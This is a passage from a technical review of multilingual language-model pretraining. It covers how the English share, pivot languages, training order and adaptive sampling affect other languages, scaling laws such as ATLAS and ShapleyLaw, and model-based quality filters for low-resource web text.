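In the substitution study, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens while English's share rose from 0 to 100 percent. The average loss in the other languages held steady up to about 40 percent English and rose once English reached 50 percent. At 40 percent English, the other languages had two fifths less text than in the run without English. Swahili, for example, had 0.67 billion tokens instead of 1.12 billion, and German had 4.0 billion instead of 6.6 billion. Transfer from English may have made up for the missing text. But the average could hide a higher loss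 in one of the smaller languages.

In the addition study, the researchers kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens in total and increased English from 22 billion tokens (20 percent of the mixture) to 134 billion (60 percent). The loss in the other languages hardly changed, although the 60-percent run took twice as much compute as the 20-percent run.

Comparing the two studies suggests that a high English share hurts other languages mainly by displacing their text. A developer who wants to protect Swahili should therefore set a minimum number of Swahili tokens instead of a maximum percentage for English. The 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern as the smaller ones. Benchmark scores in other languages did not fall in either study, even where the loss got worse, perhaps because models of this size score too low for small changes to show.

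Evidence is less consistent on the reverse effect, the harm to English from including other languages. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that more text in other languages does not harm English as long as there is enough English text. Gamayun's developers found some harm in a small study comparing two 750-million-parameter models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of English plus three other languages. The multilingual model was worse at predicting English and scored lower on an English passage-completion test. This interference may be specific to small models, but developers building one should check for it.

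Chung and colleagues had a more encouraging result with their largest models. English made up 47.7 percent of the training under natural shares and about 1 percent under UniMax, yet English scores on TyDi QA differed by only about 1 percent. They credit transfer from the other languages. The test may also have understated the difference, since the researchers had fine-tuned both models on example questions and the answers appear in a passage that the model reads. A model trained on so little English would probably lose more on questions that test its knowledge of facts.

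*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also reports a small loss in English after an existing model was trained on a further 120 billion tokens, 55 percent English and 45 percent Indian languages. On an exam-style test, accuracy rose from 32.8 to 47.2 percent in Kannada and fell from 65.6 to 63.9 percent in English. Hindi, the strongest of the Indian languages at the start, also declined slightly. A mixture with a larger share of Indian languages did not improve the overall result.

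### English or a related language as a pivot

A pivot language is a high-resource language that gets a large share of the mixture in the hope that other languages will benefit through transfer. Longpre and colleagues found that Swedish helps Norwegian, which suggests choosing a related language as the pivot. Foroutan and colleagues compared Russian with English as a pivot for 13 languages, most of them Slavic or written in Cyrillic script. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, with English as the pivot in one kind of mixture, Russian in another, and equal shares of both in a third.

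English and Russian worked about equally well at shares of up to 50 percent. Russian worked slightly better at 60 percent and above, where the other languages had little text of their own. Using both gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the broad range of English text and the similarity of Russian to many of the languages.

The lower loss with both pivots may simply reflect the additional text this mixture left for the 13 other languages. The single-pivot mixtures also included the other pivot as an ordinary language, which took up part of the remaining text. With English at 60 percent, Russian took another 9 percent, leaving 31 percent for the 13 languages. With Russian at 60 percent, English took 12 percent, leaving 28 percent. With English and Russian at 30 percent each, the 13 languages got the remaining 40 percent. Belarusian, for example, had 1.92 billion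 tokens in that run, compared with 1.49 billion with English as the single pivot and 1.34 billion with Russian.

The same figures strengthen the case for Russian over English at high shares, because Russian did better even though its mixture contained less text in the 13 languages. But the difference was small, and no mixture tested contained one pivot without the other.

### From 25 languages to 400

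Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether adding languages makes a model worse at English. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English. The remaining 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest non-English languages in FineWeb2, a newer collection of web text. They divided these 60 billion tokens among the languages either by natural shares or with τ = 3.3.

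| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, τ = 3.3 | English benchmarks, natural shares | English benchmarks, τ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Under natural shares, English loss was the same with 400 languages as with 25, but the 375 additional languages received only about 5 billion tokens between them. The 200 smallest had roughly 10 million tokens in total, far too few for the model to learn them. The result shows that a developer can include many languages in tiny amounts without harming English, but not that a model of this size can learn 400 languages without any loss in performance.

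Temperature sampling is a harder test because it gave the additional languages about 38 billion tokens. English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 even though the amount of English text stayed the same, so the model gave the correct token about 3 percent less probability on average, a small decrease. The effect on the original 25 languages was larger. Their combined text shrank from 60 billion tokens to 22 billion, and their loss rose by up to about 0.1.

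The researchers also tested adding languages without reducing the text in existing ones. Each time they doubled the number of languages, those already in the mixture kept the same number of tokens. Performance in the earlier languages remained stable under natural shares and declined less under temperature sampling than it had when their text was reduced. Noisy text in the smallest languages may explain part of the remaining decline, since *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* identifies unequal data quality as a major cause of losses in bilingual models.

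The benchmark scores are harder to explain. English scores are about seven points lower with temperature sampling than with natural shares, a large difference for models trained on the same amount of English. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from transfer from languages such as German and French, which get more text under natural shares. That transfer should also lower the English loss, but with 25 languages, where the benchmark gap is already present, the two models have almost identical English losses (2.678 and 2.675).

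They also cite in support a separate experiment in which they trained models without any English and found that English loss fell as high-resource languages took a larger share of the text. English performance tracked the share of Slavic languages even more closely than that of Germanic ones, although English is Germanic. Because the shares of all the large languages rose together, the experiment can't show which of them helped, or whether kinship with English played a part.

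Some other difference between the two series of runs, such as in the English text or the testing procedure, would explain the numbers better, but Foroutan and colleagues don't report one. Until someone repeats the experiment, developers should not assume that temperature sampling causes a seven-point drop. The English losses are more consistent and suggest that it does much less harm.

### The order in which languages appear

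A developer can also change the mixture during training. One common idea is to train the model on English first, so that it can draw on what it has learned when it trains on languages with less text. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023), models that trained on English before training on all five of the study's languages did better in Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili than models that trained on the same mixture throughout.

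Foroutan and colleagues did not find this benefit in their 3-billion-parameter models. They compared four schedules:

- all languages from the start;
- English alone for the first quarter of training, then all languages;
- English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian for the first quarter, then all languages;
- English alone for the first quarter, these four languages for the second quarter, then all languages.

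The schedules produced different learning curves, but the average loss in the remaining languages ended at about the same level under every schedule. Each time new languages entered the mixture, the model temporarily got worse in the languages it had already been trained on. The model ended up better in English under schedules that introduced English early, but those schedules also contained more English text in total, and the improvement closely followed the number of English tokens.

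The two studies may disagree because they tested different situations. With only five languages, three of which had very little text, starting with English gives the model less time to overfit on those three. In a mixture of many languages with moderate repetition, there is less overfitting to prevent.

Changing the order can still make sense when the best text is scarce. Gamayun's developers began with about 37 percent English and later raised it to about 70 percent. The resulting model caught up in English with a model trained on over 70 percent English from the start, and it stayed ahead in the other languages. But the developers also cut the share of lower-quality web text from 64 to 16 percent in the later stage, so the improvement may come as much from better text as from the order.

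*mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) instead gave small languages more weight towards the end of training. Its model, which classifies and retrieves text but can't write it, trained on 60 languages at first, then 110, and finally 1,833, while the temperature rose from 1.43 to 2 and then 3.33. The last stage used only 100 billion of about 3 trillion tokens, but it roughly doubled performance in the low-resource languages it introduced, so a model can learn a good deal about a new language late in training. The researchers compared different versions of the final stage but didn't test a model that had seen the same text from the beginning, so their results don't establish that adding languages late is better than adding them early.

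In machine translation experiments, *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) compared a temperature of 5 followed by 1 with the reverse order, and found that giving low-resource languages extra weight at the beginning worked better. These schedules were tested on such different models and tasks that none is a safe default. Mixing all languages from the start is simpler, and it did just as well outside English in the broadest direct comparison, by Foroutan and colleagues.

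### Adjusting the shares during training

All the schedules so far require the developer to decide in advance when to change the mixture. Adaptive methods change it automatically during training, based on the model's measured performance in each language. In *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving* (2026), a program regularly compares each language's loss with the average across languages, and gives languages with above-average loss more text in the next stretch of training. The program keeps each language's share of the mixture between 18 and 50 percent. The design is for just three languages and a very small amount of text, and a minimum of 18 percent would be impossible with more than five languages.

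Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive shares on 65 languages in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*. They applied the method to realignment rather than pretraining. Realignment is a later step that teaches an existing model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. One version scores each language using its average loss so far and a bonus that grows if the program has rarely chosen that language. Languages with high scores appear more often in the next batches. The bonus prevents the program from ignoring a language because of a few early results.

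Compared with equal shares, this version raised the average score by 0.67 points for XLM-R, an older model with 560 million parameters, and by 0.60 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. XLM-R's gain came mostly from low-resource languages it had not seen in pretraining, where the score rose from 53.1 to 54.5, while the score for high-resource languages stayed at 75.0. For Gemma, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the adaptive method beat equal shares in only 51 percent of individual comparisons.

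Nguyen and colleagues also used a related version of the method to learn a set of shares, then trained XLM-R again with those shares fixed. The results were slightly worse than when the shares kept changing, which suggests that the best mixture shifts during training. The differences were small, though, and have not been shown to justify the added complexity in a large pretraining run.

### What short runs with small models can miss

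Most of these experiments are far smaller than the training of a commercial model. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to about 225 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, according to Gamayun's developers. The results may not hold at that scale, where the effects could be larger or smaller.

Longer training makes repetition a bigger problem. Most languages have enough unique text for their share of a run of 100 billion tokens, but many will run out in a run of several trillion, and a temperature that looked harmless in the shorter run could mean repeating their text dozens of times. Larger models also memorise more readily, as the Yoruba results showed, but interference that appears at 1 or 3 billion parameters may weaken or disappear in them. The scaling laws in ATLAS are meant to predict such changes from smaller runs.

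Small models also can't show how the mixture affects difficult tasks. On the MMLU exam, the 3-billion-parameter models in the 400-language experiments scored between 27 and 31 percent in English, where guessing gives 25. A mixture that damaged a model's knowledge of law or medicine would barely change such a score. None of these models had instruction fine-tuning or preference training, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a difference in loss would still matter to someone using the finished assistant.

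Developers rely on small runs anyway, because they can't afford to pretrain a full-size model for every candidate mixture. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes such tests for Soofi S, a German and English model. Its developers trained models based on a 1.7-billion-parameter design for about 100 billion tokens each, keeping the English text fixed and changing only the German or multilingual part. They evaluated each model about every 10 billion tokens, which gives a learning curve instead of a single final score. If two curves are still converging or crossing when the runs end, the mixture that is ahead at 100 billion tokens may not be better for a run of several trillion.

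## Predicting a good mixture and the model size it needs

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the developer's choices, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers train many small models, record their losses, and adjust the constants in the formula until it matches the results. They can then estimate the loss of a model without training it. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes some simpler methods that find the best mixture for a small model and use it unchanged for the large one. A scaling law can also predict whether the best mixture changes with model size, and how large the model needs to be.

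Most multilingual laws extend the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

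Longpre and colleagues fitted this kind of law to models trained only on English. For 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion tokens (D), their constants give a loss of 0.67 + 0.10 + 0.23, or about 1.00. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.02, and doubling the text would lower it by about 0.06. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so either change would double the computation, and adding text would be the better use of it.

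In a multilingual model, it isn't obvious what D should be. Counting only the Norwegian text ignores what the model learns from Swedish, while counting all the text assumes a Chinese token teaches the model as much Norwegian as a Norwegian token does.

### Three ways to account for other languages

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, avoided the problem by grouping languages. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages in five families, and assumed that the loss in a family depends only on that family's own share of the mixture, p:

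L = (L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

The part in brackets is the loss the model would have if the family made up all of its training text. The exponent γ measures how much the family suffers when its share shrinks. It was 0.068 for the Germanic languages and 0.131 for the Indic ones, so halving the share raises the loss by about 5 percent in the first case and nearly 10 percent in the second. (Their Indic group includes Tamil and three other languages that linguists assign to a separate family.)

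He and colleagues found that γ stays the same as models grow, so a developer can work out the mixture with small models. They calculated the best shares for a model with 85 million parameters and used them to train one with 1.2 billion. The larger model's combined loss was less than 1 percent lower than that of a model trained on equal shares.

The way they combined the losses affected the mixture much more. When they added the five families' losses, the best share for the Indic languages was 12 percent. When they first divided each family's loss by the loss of a model trained on that family alone, the best share was 30 percent. A developer therefore has to decide how much each language matters before using any law to choose a mixture.

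To test whether language families are independent, He and colleagues held the Romance languages at a fixed share and replaced Germanic text with Slavic. The loss on the Romance languages hardly changed. However, the result would be the same if Germanic and Slavic text helped the Romance languages equally.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a case where the assumption fails. They trained models on data that was always 5 percent Chinese, with varying amounts of Japanese and Spanish. Japanese helped Chinese much more than Spanish did, probably because Japanese and Chinese share many written words. The law by He and colleagues predicts the same Chinese loss for all of these mixtures, because neither Japanese nor Spanish is related to Chinese.

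ATLAS, the law by Longpre and colleagues, gives other languages partial credit. It replaces D with an effective amount of text:

effective text = own text + w₁ × text in language 1 + w₂ × text in language 2 + w₃ × text in language 3 + w₄ × all remaining text

A weight of 0.2 means that 100 tokens of the other language count as much as 20 tokens of the target language. The three languages with their own weights are those that appear most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures. The researchers estimated the weights and the law's other constants from their training runs. The whole study has 774 runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

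ATLAS also counts repeated text for less than new text. If a language has U unique tokens and the model reads D tokens of it, with D larger than U, then:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

The constant λ determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If λ were 0.1, four epochs would be worth 3.6 epochs of new text, 40 epochs would be worth 10.8, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 11.

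Cao and colleagues based their approach on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for fairly dividing the proceeds of joint work. To find out how much Japanese contributes to Chinese, they would train a small model on every possible combination of languages, measure how much adding Japanese to a combination lowers the Chinese loss, and average the results. They then convert these contributions into scores, giving the maximum of 1 to the language that helps most, normally the target language itself.

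ShapleyLaw has the same form as the law by He and colleagues, but replaces the family's share p with the sum of all languages' shares, each multiplied by its score. Suppose that, for predicting the loss on Chinese, the scores are 1 for Chinese, 0.6 for Japanese and 0.4 for Spanish. For a mixture with 5 percent Chinese, 55 percent Japanese and 40 percent Spanish, the sum is 0.05 + 0.33 + 0.16 = 0.54. Swapping the Japanese and Spanish shares lowers the sum to 0.51 and raises the predicted loss.

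Testing every combination of ten languages would take 1,023 models. Cao and colleagues instead estimate each language's contribution during a single training run, by checking at each step whether what the model learns from one language's text also lowers its loss in another. In a trial with seven languages, these estimates correlated at 0.94 with the exact values, which had taken 127 models to compute.

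### How well the laws predict

Researchers usually report the accuracy of a law as R². A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the law does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

Longpre and colleagues fitted several laws to models trained on one language, two languages or the UniMax mixture, and then used them to predict the losses for all other mixtures. ATLAS had an R² of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the law by He and colleagues. Without the three individual weights, ATLAS reached only 0.66, so its advantage came from treating some languages separately. On held-out model sizes, including the largest, ATLAS scored 0.89 and the law by He and colleagues scored −0.65. He and colleagues designed their law to predict losses for language families rather than single languages, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

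Cao and colleagues compared the laws by testing the mixtures that each predicts to be best. They trained models of 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in ten languages and added up the losses for each language. The table shows most of the mixtures they tried. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and FineWeb-2 is the web collection that Foroutan and colleagues used.

| Source of the mixture | English share (%) | Combined loss |
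|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0 | 24.11 |
| Equal shares | 10.0 | 24.44 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 2 | 13.2 | 24.68 |
| He and colleagues | 14.1 | 24.75 |
| ATLAS | 1.5 | 25.35 |
| Shares in Common Crawl | 61.4 | 25.49 |
| Shares in FineWeb-2 | 80.6 | 27.13 |

ShapleyLaw did best, but it beat equal shares by only 1.4 percent. The mixtures from the other two laws did worse than equal shares, which need no calculation. ATLAS may predict losses well for mixtures like those in its training runs and still recommend a poor one, because searching for the lowest predicted loss can lead to unusual mixtures for which its predictions are wrong.

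In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) refitted ATLAS to their own models and compared it with a new law they proposed. The average prediction error was 0.095 for ATLAS and 0.033 for the new law, but the comparison favoured the new law because the models varied in a design feature that ATLAS ignores. On a larger model trained for longer than any used for fitting, the errors rose to 0.233 for ATLAS and 0.173 for the new law.

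In each comparison, the best law was the one designed by the researchers who ran the comparison. ShapleyLaw also has no term for repetition, but this hardly mattered in its tests because even Malay, the smallest of the ten languages, had 12 billion tokens. Cao and colleagues excluded random mixtures in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. ShapleyLaw predicted the losses of models with 3.2 billion parameters to within 2 percent, but its accuracy for languages with very little text is unknown.

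Short trials also repeat scarce text less often than the full run does. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested correcting this by shrinking the datasets along with the run. If a language has 1 billion tokens and makes up 4 percent of the training mixture, a model reads its text 40 times in a run of a trillion tokens, but only 2.5 times in a trial one-sixteenth as long. If the language's dataset is cut to 62.5 million tokens, the trial also repeats it 40 times.

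Zhou and colleagues mixed a small, high-quality English dataset with ordinary web text, so their results are not directly about languages. For their largest model, the best web share in an ordinary short trial differed by 85 percentage points from the best share in the full run. When the trial used smaller datasets, the difference was 10 points. Ordinary trials at several lengths could also reveal the trend, but reaching similar accuracy took at least 19 percent of the full run's tokens, compared with about 6 percent for the single trial with smaller datasets.

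### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues took the starting values for the weights in ATLAS from their table of transfer scores, which compare how many tokens a bilingual and a monolingual model need to reach the same loss. After English, the most widely helpful partners are French, Spanish and Hebrew, which are among the top five for 16, 13 and 11 of the 30 languages in the main table. In their summary of the study, they suggest that English, French and Spanish help so widely because the web has a lot of good and varied text in them, though that explanation fits Hebrew much less well.

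A shared script raises the average score more than a shared language family, though both help. The researchers think this is mainly because languages with the same script share tokens, so what a model learns about a token in one language can carry over to another. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It tested models that read text as images and so have no tokens to share. In these models, adding languages in a familiar script harmed performance on the existing languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts.

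Languages often don't help each other equally. Across all pairs, the score in one direction barely predicts the score in the other (the correlation is −0.11). French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi or Russian and Vietnamese differ greatly by direction. A developer looking for languages that help Vietnamese therefore can't infer them from the languages Vietnamese helps.

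The researchers directly measured pairs among only ten languages, all with a fair amount of text. For the other pairs, they took a model pretrained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. This needs one run per language instead of one per pair. They then used the directly measured pairs to convert these changes into transfer scores.

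The conversion worked well on held-out measured pairs (R² = 0.85), but that doesn't show that it works for languages with little text. The very poor scores for Urdu and Pashto are estimates from this conversion. A developer could use the table to choose a few candidate partners, then test them in small bilingual runs.

The scores also depend on model size. Larger models benefit slightly more from helpful partner languages and suffer much less from harmful ones. Which languages help which seems to depend less on size. Cao and colleagues compared contributions in models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, and the values for pairs of different languages correlated at 0.99 between the two sizes.

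### The cost of adding languages

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a separate law for the number of languages, K:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

D is now the number of tokens in each language. They trained models on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04.

The positive φ reflects the curse of multilinguality. Doubling the number of languages increases the loss from limited model size by about 8 percent (a factor of 2^0.11). The negative ψ reflects transfer, in which each language benefits from text in the others. With the same amount of text in each language, doubling the number of languages reduces the loss from limited text by about 3 percent.

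The law gives how much a developer has to enlarge the model and its total training text to add languages without raising the loss. If the number of languages grows by a factor r, the solution that takes the least compute multiplies the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the text in each language by r^(ψ/β). For four times as many languages, that means about 1.4 times the parameters and 0.68 times the text in each language. The table applies these factors to a hypothetical model.

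| | Original | Four times as many languages |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 40 |
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Tokens per language | 20 billion | 13.7 billion |
| Total tokens | 200 billion | 548 billion |
| Training compute | 1 | 3.8 |

Each language needs 32 percent less text than before, but the total is 2.74 times as large. The model also has about 1.4 times as many parameters, so training takes about 3.8 times as much compute (2.74 × 1.4). Training four separate ten-language models would take 4 times as much compute as the original, so training a single model takes slightly less. However, the single model needs about 40 percent more compute to generate an answer than a ten-language model does, because it has more parameters.

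This calculation assumes that every language has an equal share and enough text to fill it. In MADLAD-400, the web collection the researchers used, Swahili has only 0.77 billion tokens, so training on 13.7 billion would repeat the same text almost 18 times. The law for K leaves out the penalty for repetition, so it will underestimate what it takes to bring such a language up to the level of the others. Languages with very little text, such as Yoruba and Bambara, appeared only in the 50-language mixture, so most of the evidence behind the law comes from languages with more text.

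Dag and colleagues studied the more common case of unequal shares. They used temperature sampling with τ = 3.3 and expanded a small model from 50 languages to 200, also a fourfold increase. The extra compute depended on what they wanted to preserve:

- 1.75 times the original compute kept the amount of text in each of the 50 languages the same.
- 1.92 times restored their average loss, but 32 of the 50 languages were still worse off than before.
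- 2.32 times was enough for every one of the 50 to do at least as well as before, although a slightly smaller budget might also have worked.

These figures are much lower than 3.8 because the 150 new languages have little text and receive small shares. ATLAS estimated what is needed to serve all the languages equally well, while Dag and colleagues estimated what is needed to add languages without harming the old ones. In the experiments with 25 to 400 languages, there was likewise little harm to English when the added languages received small amounts of text.

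A model's design also affects how much computation and memory it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In the models by Dag and colleagues, each token passes through just one. The developer can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token, though the model takes up more memory.

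Dag and colleagues compared models trained on 12 and on 200 languages, with the same amount of text in each of the original 12. The larger set of languages raised the loss in those 12 by 0.080 in models without experts and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts, an increase 83 percent smaller. On text from two translation benchmarks, the increase was 20 to 62 percent smaller with experts.

Both results suggest that limited capacity causes much of the harm. In the study of models that read images of text, adding languages also lowered scores when the amount of text per language stayed fixed, and using a larger model more than made up for the loss. There may be no fundamental reason for the harm to be large. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the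 number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would require the same increase as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof covers only the structure of that space, not whether training would find such an efficient arrangement, and the same paper measured a decline in real models.

### The efficiency cost for English

Even when everything is scaled correctly, a multilingual model has a higher loss than a monolingual model trained with the same compute. For six languages, Longpre and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can achieve for three kinds of model: one trained on a single language with a vocabulary built for that language, one trained on a single language with a shared multilingual vocabulary, and one trained on many languages with the shared vocabulary. The shared vocabulary raised the loss, and training on many languages raised it further.

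The penalty was largest for English. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to English gaining less from other languages than they gain from English. English also has by far the most text in their collection, 2.8 trillion tokens, so an English model of this size can train without repeating any text and needs less help from other languages. For Hindi and Swahili, repetition soon limited the gains from a larger budget.

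### When a lower loss does not mean better answers

All these laws predict loss, not whether a model's answers are correct, which is what users care about. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. A model could lower its loss by getting much better at predicting common Swahili word endings without learning any more about medicine.

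Within a single language, loss is still a good guide to results on simple tests. Cao and colleagues trained models on different mixtures and compared their losses with their accuracy on three tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding. The R² between loss and accuracy ranged from 0.996 for English on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, down to 0.675 for Japanese on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

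Combining languages is harder, because the same reduction in loss can raise accuracy by different amounts in different languages. Cao and colleagues used ShapleyLaw to predict which mixture would give the best average HellaSwag score in English, German, French, Spanish and Croatian. The predicted mixture was 95.7 percent English and only 0.1 percent each German, French and Spanish. The model trained on it scored 35.6 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for equal shares. The gain in English probably outweighed declines in other languages. FineWeb-2's shares, which had given the highest combined loss across ten languages, came second with 35.5 percent.

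A developer who optimised this average would end up with a model that can barely write German. The differences are also small, and guessing alone would score 25 percent on this test. Setting a minimum for each language, as the last of the three targets in the study by Dag and colleagues does for loss, would prevent German from becoming this weak.

The effect of a change can even depend on the test. Adding experts improved accuracy on a grammar test more with 200 languages than with 12, in line with the losses. But on HellaSwag and a similar test of story endings, Dag and colleagues found smaller gains with 200 languages. Tiny models are a poor guide to the best mixture for mathematics, programming and the exam questions in MMLU because they have had too little training, according to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026).

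## Finding, filtering and translating text for languages that have little

Choosing a data mixture only divides up the text a developer already has. For most languages that text is scarce, and much of the text on the web is advertising, navigation menus or spam. A developer can keep only the best text, repeat text in training, translate text from English, have a model write new text, or add documents that contain more than one language.

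### How a quality filter works

Many multilingual training runs start from FineWeb2, a 20-terabyte collection of web text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how the cleaning procedure was adapted to each language automatically, though the results could be tested in only 14 languages. Cleaning rules are usually based on features such as word length, punctuation and document length, so they remove broken pages but keep fluent ones that contain no useful information.

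A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents by their content. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained one for each of 20 languages and released the filtered text as FineWeb2-HQ. For each language, they followed these steps:

1. Collect up to 80,000 good examples, such as exam questions and model answers to users' requests.
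2. Take the same number of random FineWeb2 documents as bad examples, on the assumption that most web pages are not very informative.
3. Use an existing multilingual model to turn the beginning of each document into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content.
4. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart by their embeddings.
5. Score every document in the collection and keep those with the highest scores.

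They tested the filter by training models with 1 billion parameters on 119 billion tokens in a single language. In Chinese, German and French, they kept the top 10 percent of documents, and the resulting models needed only about 20 billion tokens to match the final accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish, where they kept 56 and 65 percent because a stricter filter would have left too little text.

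The good examples included questions from MMLU, one of the tests used to judge the models, so the filter might have favoured pages containing test questions. To check this, Messmer and colleagues removed documents that shared long word sequences with the English and French tests, and the models trained on filtered text stayed ahead. The filter could still favour pages that resemble an exam in subject or style, which would raise test scores more than it would help users.

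Strict filtering also means more repetition. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of text and the training mixture needs 4 billion. A model would train on the unfiltered text four times, but on the best 10 percent 40 times. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) tested this tradeoff in Arabic. Keeping 56 percent of the documents gave an average score of 37.6, keeping 20 percent and repeating them five times gave 37.1, and keeping 10 percent and repeating them ten times gave 37.0. The differences are small, but the stricter filters didn't help.

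A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. FineWeb2 removed duplicate pages but recorded how many copies each had. It used these counts and the filtering results to decide which documents to repeat, and this improved the models trained on the data.

Filters can also remove whole varieties of a language. The examples of good text are mostly exam questions, encyclopedia text and answers from assistants, while Turki and colleagues assume that random web pages consist mainly of boilerplate, informal prose and noise. A forum post in Moroccan Arabic could easily get a low score, even though a model needs such text to understand people who write that way. The tests in these studies mostly cover school knowledge, reasoning and reading in the standard language, so losing this text would barely change the results. Developers can ask speakers to read a sample of the rejected documents,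 and reserve part of the training mixture for dialects and informal writing.

### Filters for languages without labelled examples

A separate classifier for each language requires thousands of good examples, which many languages lack. Messmer and colleagues couldn't find enough in Danish for one version of their filter. Two studies from 2026 tried using a classifier trained on languages with examples to filter text in languages without them. Both rely on multilingual embeddings, which represent documents with similar content as similar numbers, even when the documents are in different languages.

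Turki and colleagues pooled examples from many languages to train a single classifier. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. The table shows the average test scores.

| Language | No quality classifier | Classifier for that language | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 36.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| French | 39.5 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
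| Arabic | not reported | 37.1 | 37.6 |

Arabic has much less text than the other three languages, so it comes closest to testing whether the method helps languages with little text. Its score rose by 0.5 points, only slightly more than the 0.3 points by which scores changed when the researchers repeated the process with a different random sample.

They also filtered French text with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic examples. The resulting model scored 41.5, compared with 40.9 for the model that used the French classifier. French scores varied by 0.8 points between random samples, so the two classifiers did about equally well. The Nordic classifier may have learned to recognise good writing in general, or just formatting that looks the same in every language, such as that of Wikipedia articles.

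In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) scored the quality of text in other languages without needing good examples in those languages. They used a language model to translate a sample of about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original document. The network can score new documents without translating them.

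In English and the 20 languages with the most text, this worked about as well as the pooled classifier. The average score for 1-billion-parameter models was 41.4 with the better of the two adapted classifiers, 41.2 with the pooled one and 38.5 without either. The adapted classifier also did about as well as the pooled one on a test of cultural knowledge, where 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.6 and 61.4 respectively. A version trained only on English documents scored 59.3, so including documents from other languages may help preserve local knowledge.

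The results for low-resource languages are encouraging but indirect. In eight languages ranked between 21st and 100th by amount of text, the researchers compared web pages with encyclopedia-style articles written by a language model. The classifier gave the articles higher scores, even in languages left out of its training, including Basque, which is unrelated to any other living language. It gave lower scores overall to text in languages it hadn't been trained on, so developers should set the cutoff separately for each language.

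For languages beyond the top 100, Sabolčec and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with those of three large language models and found that they generally agreed. But the large models may not handle these languages well either, and all the scores could reflect the same superficial features. The researchers did not separately measure whether filtering improves a model's answers in these languages. Keeping only the top 10 percent of the text would also leave very little in most of them.

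### The ÜberWeb study

Filtering one language's text may also improve a model's performance in another. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested this in its ÜberWeb study, *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (February 2026). The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.

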